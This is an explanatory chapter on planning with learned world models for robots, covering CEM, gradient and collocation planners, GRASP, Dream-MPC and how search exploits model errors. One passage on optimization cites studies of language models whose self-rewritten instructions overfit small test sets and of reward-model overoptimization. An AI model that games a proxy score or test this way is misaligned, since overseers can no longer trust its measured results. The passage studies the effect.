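A common remedy for early stalling is to blend each new spread with the old one. The planner in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives the old spread a weight of 70% and the old mean a weight of 15% in each round. With these weights, the mean in the narrow-start example above reaches 1.35 after two rounds and 1.79 after three.

**Warm starts.** A planner that replans after every action or two can drop the executed actions from its previous plan and use the rest as the initial mean for the next search. With this method, Zholus and colleagues use 15 rounds for the first plan and 10 for each later one. A warm start helps less when the previous plan was bad, because the new search begins in the same region.

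### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe a complete system of this kind in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on about 62 hours of video from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no rewards or task labels. The resulting world model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, short for "action-conditioned".

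An action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. The cost, which Assran and colleagues call an energy, is the L1 distance between the predicted and goal feature maps. For each action, the planner runs ten rounds of CEM with 800 samples and ten elites. The horizon is one step, so the planner looks for the single action whose predicted result is most like the goal image. The robot executes that action, then replans. Assran and colleagues found that longer horizons also worked reasonably well but took more time, and that one step was enough for these tasks because the robot could move directly towards each goal image.

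They tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy pretrained on over a million robot trajectories and then fine-tuned on Droid. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, average | Octo, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
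| Grasp a cup | 70 | 60 | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 30 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Move a held cup | 90 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Move a held box | 80 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Pick and place a cup | 80 | 80 | 80 | 15 |
| Pick and place a box | 80 | 50 | 65 | 10 |

The planner did much better than the policy on most tasks that involve an object, though each average comes from only 20 trials. It had the most trouble with grasping. The gripper has to go over the rim of the cup, so a small error in position makes it miss, and it has to open wide enough to fit around the box. Oddly, the robot completed the pick-and-place task with the box more often than the grasp alone. It had two intermediate goal images to guide it in pick-and-place, but only one final image for the grasp.

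In a test of the cost's accuracy on a single reaching action, the correct action was to move 10 cm along one axis, and the predicted cost was lowest at about 5 cm in the same direction. The search would pick the right direction but roughly half the distance. Replanning makes up for such an error. In the reaching trials, the hand moved closer to the target with every step and ended within 4 cm of it.

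The model inferred directions less reliably from some camera positions than from others. It does not receive the camera's position as input, so it has to infer from the image which way is forward, often without the robot's base in view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand and used the best one for all their experiments. They later moved the camera around the table and compared the robot's random movements with the actions the model inferred from the images. The inferred directions were rotated by an angle that changed almost linearly with the camera's position. For movements of about 5 cm, the average error was 1.6 cm. Because the error is mostly a rotation, a short calibration could correct it, but the reported trials used none, so their success rates apply to a well-chosen camera position. Sampling more action sequences would not correct the error, because the search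 would still be using the wrong axes.

### RoboJEPA and Slot-JEPA

RoboJEPA, a family of world models, extends this approach to much more data and larger predictors. Zholus and colleagues trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. On a real Franka arm, the planner receives only one image of the final state. It searches five steps ahead with 4,096 samples and 20 elites per round, and the robot executes two actions before the next search. The hand's orientation stays fixed, which keeps the search small by reducing each action to four numbers.

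In 30 trials per task, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped the object in 67% of trials, held it in the air until the end in 50%, and placed it at its target in 27%. The smallest model scored 30%, 2% and 17%. The search settings were the same for every model, so the larger model's higher scores come from better predictions. The 2-billion-parameter model did slightly better at placing the object, however, succeeding in 31% of trials. These figures are not directly comparable with V-JEPA 2-AC's 80% and 65% on pick-and-place, because that system had intermediate images to follow.

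A simulated task shows how planning over a longer horizon depends on the model's training and size. The robot's hand had to take a detour to reach a point on the far side of a kitchen appliance, and the planner searched five steps ahead. Models trained on rollouts of only two steps gave erratic results, with a 300-million-parameter model beating a one-billion-parameter model. When Zholus and colleagues extended the training rollouts to ten steps and added higher-resolution images, performance rose predictably with training compute. Models below 300 million parameters still left the hand stuck on the near side.

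*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps CEM but changes both the model and the cost. Its model divides an image into regions that roughly follow objects and predicts where each region will move. The cost includes the work needed to shift each predicted region onto the matching region of the goal image, known as optimal transport. This transport cost keeps falling as an object approaches its goal position, even before the two overlap. An ordinary patch-by-patch distance hardly changes until they overlap, so when the object is far away, all the candidates score about the same and CEM selects its elites almost at random.

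On 108 simulated robot-arm cases, Slot-JEPA succeeded in 93 and a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1 features and L1 distance in 38. The gap was widest on placing an object, where Slot-JEPA succeeded in 23 of 30 cases and the other planner in none. As extra help, the weaker planner received the true target position until the hand was within 30 cm. Replacing only its predictor with the one from Slot-JEPA raised its total to 63. The rest of the gain, to 93, came with the object regions and the new cost. Wen and colleagues also use a form of warm start within each decision. The first part of the search uses two fixed cameras, and the next part uses the wrist camera to refine the resulting distribution.

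### Why sampling becomes expensive

The number of predictor steps in one search is the product of samples, rounds and horizon. The table gives this number for systems already described. Cosmos is a video generation model that Assran and colleagues adapted to robot control as a comparison.

| System | Samples per round | Rounds | Horizon | Predictor steps per search | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
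| Cosmos | 80 | 10 | 1 | 800 | 4 minutes |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 800 | 10 | 1 | 8,000 | 16 seconds |
| RoboJEPA, first plan | 4,096 | 15 | 5 | 307,200 | several seconds, many GPUs |
| RoboJEPA, later plans | 4,096 | 10 | 5 | 204,800 | several seconds, many GPUs |

Assran and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos on the same type of graphics card. Each candidate took about 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 milliseconds with Cosmos. An 18-step pick-and-place attempt takes about five minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and over an hour with Cosmos. In the laboratory where they compared the two, Cosmos reached a position in 80% of trials but never completed pick-and-place. Cosmos had only a tenth as many samples, so its lower success may be partly due to the smaller search rather than to worse predictions.

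Extra processors shorten only part of this work. The candidates in a round are independent, so RoboJEPA's planner spreads them over a cluster and pools the results to choose the elites. But each round depends on the previous one, and each step of a rollout depends on the state before it. A RoboJEPA search with ten rounds and a horizon of five therefore takes at least 50 predictor steps in sequence, however many GPUs are available.

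A longer horizon also makes the search harder. Assran and colleagues note that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. If each number in a plan has a one-in-two chance of falling in a useful range, a random plan of one RoboJEPA action, which has four numbers, is good one time in 16. A plan of five actions has 20 numbers and is good about one time in a million, so a batch of 4,096 random plans would rarely contain a good one.

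CEM can improve all the numbers in a plan a little in each round. But it receives only one cost per sequence, and the longer the plan, the less that cost reveals about each number. Consider an idealized case in which $D$ numbers contribute equally and independently to the cost. Keeping the best 20 of 4,096 candidates moves each mean in the right direction by about $2.9/\sqrt{D}$ spreads. Because the new mean is an average of only 20 elites, it also has a random error of about 0.22 spreads. The movement in the right direction is 1.45 spreads with four numbers and 0.65 with 20. With 200 numbers, or 50 actions, it is 0.21, no larger than the random error. The planner then needs more elites and more samples, or many more rounds with slower narrowing. Adding dimensions to each action has the same effect as adding steps, so fixing the hand's orientation helps as much as shortening the horizon.

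A planner can sample more action sequences in the same time if each prediction takes less computation. LeWorldModel's latent state is a single vector of 192 numbers, compact enough that Maes and colleagues complete a full plan in under one second. They report a 48-fold speedup over DINO-WM, which would put DINO-WM's time at up to 48 seconds. When they gave both planners the same amount of computation, LeWorldModel was clearly more successful on Push-T and on the cube task. Faster prediction can therefore raise the success rate as well as shorten planning time, provided the smaller representation still contains the information the task needs.

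Another way is to start from a better guess, by sampling around actions that a learned policy proposes for the current image and goal instead of around zero. PiJEPA and TD-MPC2 both use a policy for this warm start. RoboJEPA has no policy to guide its sampling, which Zholus and colleagues list as a limitation. The benefit depends on how good the policy is at the task. If the policy proposes going around the wrong side of an obstacle and the initial spread is narrow, the search can stall there, as the one-dimensional example stalled short of its goal. A wider spread lets the planner correct the policy, but it requires some of the extra samples that the warm start was meant to avoid.

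## Searching by gradient descent through the model

A sampling search gets one number from each rollout, its cost. But the predictor is a neural network, so a program can also calculate how the predicted cost would change if any number in the plan changed slightly. Gradient-based planning starts from one action sequence, computes this gradient for every action, and moves each action a small step in the direction that lowers the cost:

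$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta\, \frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The planner repeats this update tens or hundreds of times. Computing one gradient takes roughly as much computation as three rollouts and shows how the cost changes with every number in the plan, whether there are 20 or 2,000. However, the gradient can become unusable over a long horizon, and following it can lead to a bad plan that no small change improves.

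### How an early action affects the final cost

The first action changes the second latent state, which changes the third, and so on to the last. The chain rule multiplies these effects. For the squared distance to the goal,

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_1} = 2\,(\hat z_{H+1} - z_g)^\top\, J_H\, J_{H-1} \cdots J_2\, B_1, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t)}{\partial \hat z_t}, \qquad B_1 = \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_1, a_1)}{\partial a_1}$$

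Each $J_t$ is a Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each number in the next state changes with each number in the current one. The product contains $H-1$ of these matrices for a horizon of $H$ steps.

Suppose the latent state is a single number and the model is $z' = 1.2z + a$. Every $J_t$ is then 1.2, and the final state changes by $1.2^{H-1}$ for each unit of change in the first action. This sensitivity is about 2 at a horizon of 5 and about 7,600 at a horizon of 50. The sensitivity to the last action is 1 in both cases.

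A steep cost requires small steps, because a large one overshoots the minimum and lands at a higher cost. In this example, the largest stable step size is 0.085 at horizon 5 and about five billionths at horizon 50. Suppose the latent state also contains a second number that is multiplied by 0.8 at each time step and has its own action. With half the largest stable step size, gradient descent halves that number's error in 3 updates at horizon 5, but needs about 47 million updates at horizon 50. Adam, an optimizer that scales the step separately for each number in the plan, would largely fix the slowdown in this example. It helps less when the same actions affect both parts of the state.

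*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) proves that the steepness of the cost grows exponentially with the horizon in any linear system where actions can influence a direction that grows over time. If all directions shrink, early actions get almost no gradient. For example, if each step multiplies the state by 0.8, the sensitivity to the first of 50 actions is about 0.00002.

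Planning gradients can degrade more through a learned model than through the real physics. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) computed planning gradients for a simulated pendulum. Gradients through the simulator stayed at a reasonable size as the horizon grew. Gradients through the learned model became much noisier, and for an earlier planner that starts from random actions, the signal-to-noise ratio fell sharply beyond ten steps.

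The same multiplication amplifies prediction errors, which affects sampling as well as gradient descent. Terver and colleagues derive a bound on the accumulated error. With a factor of 1.2 per step, the bound is about 7 times the one-step error after 5 steps and about 45,000 times after 50.

### Local minima in the wall task

Gradient descent can also fail when the gradient is accurate. Suppose the wall in the door task runs along $x = 0$, with the dot at $(-2, 0)$, the goal at $(2, 0)$ and the door at $(0, 3)$. For this example, the cost is the squared distance from the dot's position to the goal, used in place of latent distance. A plan that heads straight for the goal ends against the wall at $(0, 0)$, with a cost of 4.

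No small change improves this plan. Pushing harder to the right leaves the dot where it is, so the cost stays the same. Moving the end point 0.5 up along the wall raises the cost to 4.25, and moving it all the way to the door raises it to 13. The cost can fall to 0 on the other side of the wall, but gradient descent only makes changes that lower the cost, so it stops at a cost of 4.

CEM can avoid this trap because its samples are far apart. If one of them goes through the door and ends at $(1, 1)$, it has a cost of 2 and becomes an elite, regardless of the cost of the plans in between. Adding noise to gradient descent has a similar effect only if the noise is large enough. Terver and colleagues added noise to the actions after every gradient step, but the noise had a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with 1 for typical actions.

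### Treating intermediate states as free variables

Collocation, an older method from robotics and optimal control, avoids the long product of Jacobians. The planner optimizes the intermediate states directly, alongside the actions, and penalizes any state that does not follow from the one before it. Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation*, applied this idea to latent states learned from images. Their method, LatCo, maximizes predicted reward. Written as a cost, with $c$ for the negative reward, its objective is

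$$\sum_t c(z_t) \;+\; \sum_t \lambda_t \left( \lVert z_{t+1} - \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t) \rVert^2 - \epsilon \right)$$

The search alternates between taking a gradient step on all the states and actions and adjusting the multipliers $\lambda_t$. Each multiplier rises while the jump at its step is larger than the tolerance $\epsilon$ allows, and falls once the jump is small enough.

The planner can therefore break the laws of motion early in the search. In one of Rybkin and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to push a thermos with a stick. In the early plans, the stick flies through the air by itself and moves the thermos to its target. As the penalties grow, the search has to find actions that pick up the stick and move it. A search over actions alone rarely discovers the grasp, because random actions seldom produce one.

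Each penalty links only two neighboring states, so a gradient does not have to pass through the whole rollout. Psenka and colleagues prove that for linear systems this keeps the steepness below a limit that does not depend on the horizon. For the model $z' = 1.2z + a$, the limit is about 21, compared with about 380 million for an ordinary rollout of 50 steps. This removes the need for tiny gradient steps but does not guarantee fast convergence. The predictor can also process all the time steps in parallel, because each one starts from its own free state.

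But treating the states as free variables creates a new kind of local minimum. In the wall task, the planned states can run straight through the wall, with a single impossible jump in the middle. Psenka and colleagues show a plan stuck like this, where no small change to the states or actions reduces the penalty.

### GRASP

Psenka and colleagues designed their planner, GRASP, to escape such plans. GRASP also deals with a weakness of image-based models. When the researchers changed latent states far from the goal very slightly along the gradient, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal in one step without acting. A search that can adjust the states freely may therefore satisfy the penalties without finding useful actions.

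GRASP prevents this by treating the state that enters the predictor as a constant when it computes gradients. In the formula, a bar marks these constants:

$$\sum_t \lVert \mathrm{pred}(\bar z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_t \lVert \mathrm{pred}(\bar z_t, a_t) - z_g \rVert^2$$

The first sum pulls each state towards the prediction from the state before it, and adjusts each action to produce the next state. On its own, it would let the plan settle on whatever the current actions happen to do, near the goal or not. The second sum therefore pulls every one-step prediction towards the goal. The search proceeds as follows:

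1. Place the intermediate states near a straight line from the current latent state to the goal, with some noise, and set all actions to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on the states and actions.
3. Add random noise to the states, but not to the actions.
4. After every 100 repetitions of steps 2 and 3, roll out the actions from the real starting state and take 25 ordinary gradient steps through the whole rollout.

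The noise lets states that cross a wall drift until some of them lie on a possible route, and the actions then adjust to follow it. The ordinary gradient steps turn this rough route into a plan that works from the starting state. On Push-T at a horizon of 40, removing these steps reduced success from 59.0% to 1.6%. Letting gradients flow through the state inputs reduced it to 46.6%. Removing the noise reduced it only to 54.8%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

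The table shows success rates on Push-T and, in brackets, the median time of successful searches. Each figure comes from 500 trials.

| Horizon | CEM | LatCo | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% (35 s) | 15.0% (598 s) | 51.0% (18 s) | 59.0% (9 s) |
| 50 | 30.2% (96 s) | 4.2% (1,115 s) | 37.6% (76 s) | 43.4% (15 s) |
| 60 | 7.2% (83 s) | 2.0% (232 s) | 16.4% (147 s) | 26.2% (49 s) |
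| 70 | 7.8% (156 s) | 0% | 12.0% (103 s) | 16.0% (80 s) |
| 80 | 2.8% (132 s) | 0% | 6.4% (161 s) | 10.4% (59 s) |

GRASP had the highest success rate at horizons of 50 and above, but at horizon 80 it failed in nine of ten trials. At horizons of 10 to 30, CEM matched or beat it on Push-T, a maze and a wall task. LatCo's poor results come from an adapted version, because Rybkin and colleagues designed the method to learn from rewards rather than to reach a goal image.

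Psenka and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the learned model predicted that the plan would reach the goal. The table therefore compares how well the planners search and does not measure task outcomes. A plan would count as a success even if the model's prediction that it would reach the goal was wrong.

The model in these trials predicts five moves at a time, so a plan of 50 moves takes only ten predictor steps. The product of Jacobians over ten steps may still be manageable, and local minima may cause more of plain gradient descent's failures than exploding gradients do.

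### Dream-MPC

Like TD-MPC2's sampling search, Spieler and Behnke's planner, Dream-MPC, starts from actions proposed by a learned policy, but it improves them with gradients. They added it to TD-MPC2 and to BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 that trains its policy to imitate its planner.

For each decision, Dream-MPC runs the policy inside the world model to produce five three-step action sequences. It blends in a tenth of the previous plan, takes one gradient step on each sequence, and executes the first action of the best one. This takes 15 predictor steps, compared with 9,216 for the MPPI search in TD-MPC2.

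Dream-MPC also penalizes plans whose value is uncertain. Several value networks estimate each state, and the uncertainty $u$ is the mean of their estimates times their standard deviation. The planner maximizes

$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \left( \gamma^h\, \hat r_h - \lambda u_h \right) + \gamma^H\, \hat Q_H - \lambda u_H$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat Q_H$ is the estimated value at the end of the plan, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. Suppose that two plans differ only in their final value, and ignore discounting. The networks give one plan an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 2, so the penalty is 2 and the score is 98. They give the other an average of 104 with a standard deviation of 8, so the penalty is 8.3 and the score is 95.7. The planner chooses the plan with the lower but more certain value.

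Spieler and Behnke tested on 24 simulated tasks, eight from each of three benchmarks. The table shows average returns for DeepMind Control and HumanoidBench, and average success rates for Meta-World. Higher is better for both.

| Trained model | Benchmark | Policy alone | MPPI | Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | DeepMind Control | 367 | 657 | 433 |
| TD-MPC2 | HumanoidBench | 224 | 761 | 379 |
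| TD-MPC2 | Meta-World | 38% | 67% | 62% |
| BMPC | DeepMind Control | 706 | 711 | 725 |
| BMPC | HumanoidBench | 428 | 769 | 874 |
| BMPC | Meta-World | 83% | 58% | 79% |

With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, Dream-MPC did better than the policy alone but worse than MPPI. With BMPC's stronger policy, Dream-MPC beat MPPI on all three benchmarks, and its average normalized score over the 24 tasks was 20.5% higher. But on Meta-World, the BMPC policy did slightly better without planning. Each result comes from three training runs with ten test episodes each, so small differences mean little.

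In Dream-MPC, the starting point of the search mattered far more than the uncertainty term. On a humanoid running task, the full method's return was 531. The return was 524 without the uncertainty term and 7 when the search started from random actions, even with 512 candidates and five gradient steps. The uncertainty term helped more when Dream-MPC also chose the actions during training.

Dream-MPC made far fewer predictions than MPPI, but this saved almost no time on a graphics card. On Acrobot, where each action is a single number, a decision took 18.2 milliseconds with Dream-MPC and 18.8 with MPPI in BMPC. MPPI's candidates run in parallel, while a gradient step also needs a backward pass. All these tests used learned rewards and values, so they don't show how well the method would work with a goal image.

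### Combining CEM with gradients

If no policy is available, sampling can provide the starting points. Homanga Bharadhwaj, Kevin Xie and Florian Shkurti proposed this in 2020 in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*. In each round, the planner samples a batch of action sequences, improves them with gradient steps, then selects the elites and refits the distribution as in ordinary CEM. They reported faster convergence than with CEM alone.

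In the wall task, the hybrid can succeed only if at least one sequence in the random batch goes through the door. Gradient steps could then bring that sequence's end point closer to the goal without needing a better sample, but they require more computation for every candidate.

### Comparing the optimizers on the same models

Terver and colleagues ran CEM, Adam, plain gradient descent and Nevergrad on the same trained models. Nevergrad is a library of optimizers that need no gradients, and its automatic setting always chose a method related to CEM that narrows its search more slowly. Each cell gives the result for DINO-WM, then for Terver and colleagues' own best model, both with the L2 cost. The results are success rates in percent, except in the last row, where a higher score means the planned actions were closer to those in a recording.

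| Task | CEM | Nevergrad | Adam | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 82 / 84 | 54 / 73 | 15 / 18 | 15 / 18 |
| Wall | 64 / 79 | 25 / 35 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Push-T | 66 / 70 | 48 / 48 | 8 / 9 | 8 / 9 |
| Meta-World Reach | 45 / 58 | 28 / 29 | 62 / 55 | 62 / 55 |
| Meta-World Reach-Wall | 35 / 42 | 28 / 21 | 50 / 40 | 50 / 40 |
| Robocasa Reach | 19 / 25 | 26 / 31 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Robocasa Place | 22 / 31 | 27 / 37 | 22 / 11 | 22 / 11 |
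| Droid (action score) | 39 / 48 | 36 / 40 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

CEM with L2 was the best choice overall. Nevergrad did better on the two tasks from Robocasa, a kitchen simulator, and needed no tuning. The gradient methods did best only on the two Meta-World tasks, and only with DINO-WM; with the other model, CEM did slightly better. Terver and colleagues think gradient methods do well on Meta-World because the cost there is fairly smooth and the arm can usually approach its goal directly, whereas the maze, wall and pushing tasks often require a detour.

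Two other differences may have contributed. The planner replanned during episodes on Meta-World but not on Maze, Wall or Push-T. Terver and colleagues also chose the CEM settings after a careful grid search, but describe no similar search for the gradient methods.

Other studies suggest that such choices matter a great deal. On Wall, Agrawal and colleagues reached 80% with Adam and an unmodified DINO-WM, close to the 82% they got with CEM. Their planner replanned, and its cost also included the distance from intermediate states to the goal. Psenka and colleagues tuned every planner and reached about 92% with plain gradient descent on a wall task, though again according to the learned model. The near-zero result on Wall therefore seems to be due to the particular setup as well as a weakness of gradient descent.

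Agrawal and colleagues still found that gradient descent did worse than CEM on other tasks. Before they fine-tuned the model on adversarial examples, gradient descent succeeded in 76% of trials on Push-T and 68% on a maze, while CEM succeeded in 92% on both. They also found that gradient descent sometimes lowers the predicted cost by exploiting errors in the model.

### Choosing between sampling and gradients

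CEM with L2 distance is a sensible default when a plan contains up to a few dozen numbers and the computer can roll out hundreds of candidates per decision. It is also the safer choice when the agent has to go around obstacles or make contact with objects. Gradients become more attractive in four situations:

- **The horizon is long.** On Push-T, both gradient descent and GRASP overtook CEM between 40 and 50 moves, or 80 to 100 numbers per plan. If the task also requires detours, GRASP or a hybrid is a better candidate than plain gradient descent.
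- **Each action has many numbers.** Agrawal and colleagues planned human body movements with 48 numbers per action, so a plan of 16 actions has 768. At their longest horizon, gradient descent ended closer to the target pose than CEM did with the same model.
- **The cost is smooth, or a good policy is available.** A simple check for smoothness is to run gradient descent from several random plans. If the final predicted costs differ widely, the search is getting stuck in local minima.
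- **Time is short and the computer cannot run many rollouts in parallel.** On Push-T, Agrawal and colleagues' gradient planner took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes per plan on one graphics card. CEM took between a few minutes and more than half an hour.

The evidence for this rule is uneven. The crossover at 40 to 50 moves comes from a single task, with success predicted by the model. The evidence for using gradients when each action has many numbers comes mainly from one dataset of recorded movements, and Dream-MPC lost to MPPI on humanoid tasks with 61 numbers per action when its policy was weak. Terver and colleagues' interpretation that smoothness matters is based largely on two reaching tasks. No real robot executed the plans in any of these comparisons, and Agrawal and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether their gradient planner could run reliably and fast enough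 on one.

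## How search exploits errors in the model

Some plans get a low predicted cost because they would work well, and others only because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome. A search for the lowest predicted cost favors both. Selecting a plan because of such an error is called model exploitation. In the extreme case, the search returns an adversarial plan, which the model predicts will reach the goal but which fails when the agent executes it. Keeping the lowest of many imperfect predictions is enough to cause this, even though no part of the planner looks for the model's mistakes.

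### The lowest of many noisy predictions

Suppose that CEM draws 300 action sequences that would all turn out equally well. The model's error on each one is an independent random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. The predictions are right on average, but the planner does not pick an average one. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard Gaussian distribution:

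$$(0.2069 \,\ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$$

Suppose 300 candidate plans have the same true cost, and the model's errors in predicting it are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. On average, the lowest prediction is about $2.9s$ too low, so the chosen plan looks better than it is by that amount. The gap grows slowly with the number of plans, to about $3.2s$ for 900 and $3.8s$ for 9,000. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse.

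Real candidates also differ in quality. Let $C$ be a candidate's realized cost and $\hat C = C + e$ its predicted cost, with an error $e$ that is independent of $C$. The best straight-line estimate of $C$ from $\hat C$ has the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(C, \hat C)}{\mathrm{var}(\hat C)} = \frac{\mathrm{var}(C)}{\mathrm{var}(C) + \mathrm{var}(e)}$$

In a regression of realized cost $C$ on predicted cost, the numerator of the slope is $\mathrm{var}(C)$ because the error is uncorrelated with $C$. The slope is the fraction of a predicted advantage that is realized on average. If the slope is 0.9, candidates with a predicted cost 10 below the mean have a realized cost 9 below the mean on average.

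The table gives the formula's results for the best of 300 candidates, assuming that costs and errors are Gaussian and that the error spread (standard deviation) is 1. Advantages are relative to the average candidate.

| Spread of realized costs | Real share | Winner's predicted advantage | Real part | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 9.1 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
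| 0.5 | 20% | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 0% | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |

The Gaussian formula also works reasonably well outside planning. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. Across nine settings, the formula predicted what share of the best rewrite's measured advantage was real, with an average error of 6 percentage points. It overestimated that share when a few rewrites were far worse than the rest. With only 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage was real.

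Hu and Tang also separate errors that all candidates share from errors specific to each one. Shared errors do not affect the planner's choice. If a world model underestimates the cost of every candidate by 5, for example, the ranking stays the same. Errors can lead the planner to pick a worse plan only when they differ between candidates.

### Why a longer search can make a plan worse

As CEM narrows its sampling distribution, the candidates become more alike, so both their realized costs and the model's errors on them become more similar. The share of the variation in predicted cost that comes from realized cost falls only if the differences in realized cost shrink faster than the differences in error. This usually happens near a good plan, because the realized cost is almost flat close to its minimum, while the model's error may keep changing at a steady rate as the plan changes.

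This reasoning predicts that progress slows, but it does not explain why a plan would get worse. With independent Gaussian errors, the real share is never negative, so a lower predicted cost still means a lower realized cost on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reached the same conclusion about reward models, networks trained to score a language model's answers. But in their experiments, the true score rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. They concluded that the errors had a different distribution or that another mechanism was involved. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which a higher predicted reward means a lower true reward.

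Search can exploit a model error that grows in the direction the search is moving. Suppose a dot has to move 2 units to the right, and the plan is a single number $a$. The dot actually moves $a$ units, but the model predicts it will move only $a/2$.

| Action $a$ | Predicted position | Predicted cost | Realized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
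| 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A search that starts at 0 and gradually moves towards 4 passes the best action halfway. Both costs fall until that point. After it, the predicted cost keeps falling but the realized cost rises, and the final plan leaves the dot as far from the goal as it was at the start. The predicted cost therefore can't be used to decide when to stop.

### A limit on the damage

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a limit on how much a wrong model can cost the planner. Let $\hat u$ be the candidate with the lowest predicted cost and $u^*$ the one with the lowest realized cost. The regret is the difference between their realized costs, $C(\hat u) - C(u^*)$. Let $g$ be the largest gap between predicted and realized cost, in either direction, over all the candidates. Then the regret is at most $2g$:

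$$C(\hat u) \;\le\; \hat C(\hat u) + g \;\le\; \hat C(u^*) + g \;\le\; C(u^*) + 2g$$

The first step holds because no prediction is off by more than $g$. The second holds because $\hat u$ has the lowest predicted cost of all the candidates, including $u^*$. The third holds because the prediction for $u^*$ is also off by at most $g$.

No smaller multiple of $g$ would bound the regret in every case. Suppose one plan has a realized cost of 10 and another has 14, and the model predicts 12 for both. The largest gap, $g$, is then 2, and if the planner picks the second plan, the regret is 4.

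A planner may also fail to find the lowest predicted cost, for example when CEM returns the mean of its distribution. The difference between the predicted cost of its plan and the minimum is then added to the bound. The bound applies only to realized cost, so a plan may still reach a low cost without completing the task.

The bound can be far larger than the actual regret. In the example where the model underestimates every cost by 5, the bound is 10 but the regret is zero. Subtracting the error that all candidates share gives a tighter bound, equal to the difference between the largest and smallest errors among the candidates.

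### Why underestimates do most of the harm

The same proof can keep the two errors separate. Since $\hat C(\hat u) \le \hat C(u^*)$,

$$C(\hat u) - C(u^*) \;\le\; \big[\hat C(u^*) - C(u^*)\big] + \big[C(\hat u) - \hat C(\hat u)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the model overestimates the cost of the best plan, and the second is how much it underestimates the cost of the chosen plan. If the model overestimates the cost of the chosen plan, the second bracket is negative and the agent does better than predicted.

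Underestimating a plan's cost usually does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose that 20 of 300 candidates are good, with a realized cost of 1, and the other 280 have a cost of 10. If an otherwise accurate model predicts a cost of 20 for 19 of the good plans, the planner still picks the remaining one. If it predicts a cost of 0 for just one of the bad plans, the planner picks that plan. You et al. conclude that only underestimates affect the regret, but their own inequality shows that this is slightly too strong, because overestimating the best plan's cost can keep the planner from choosing it.

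You et al. call a candidate a "hole" if it is predicted to be the best but is actually bad. They argue that a completely linear model cannot have holes because its predicted cost has a single minimum. But the model that halved every movement is linear, and its single minimum is in the wrong place.

### Why a low average prediction error is not enough

Developers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error on held-out recordings. A low average error does not guarantee low regret, even when the recordings include everything the planner will try. If a model is exact on 8,999 of 9,000 candidates and badly underestimates the cost of the last one, its average error is tiny, but the planner may well choose that candidate.

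The planner also visits different states from those in the recordings. You et al. compare the two distributions. If the planner visits each type of state at most $w$ times as often as the recordings do, its mean squared prediction error is at most $w$ times the error measured on the recordings. But if its candidates reach states that never occur in the recordings, no such limit exists, because a model could predict every recording perfectly and be arbitrarily wrong on those states.

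In one study, three copies of a world model trained on Push-T with different random seeds had similar validation errors, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but planning with CEM succeeded in 78%, 84% and 92% of trials. Across all the study's runs on Push-T and a two-room task, the rank correlation between validation error and success was only 0.02. The correlation between success and a score for the model's accuracy on rollouts the planner could reach was 0.62. During one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest validation error succeeded in 90% of trials and another checkpoint in 98%.

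These results come from only three seeds per setting, so chance may account for part of the spread. The three Push-T models also had similar errors, so it remains unclear how well validation error distinguishes models that differ a lot. RoboJEPA's larger predictors, for example, generally planned better than its smaller ones. When You and colleagues selected models by reachable-rollout score, the result was no better than when they selected by planning success.

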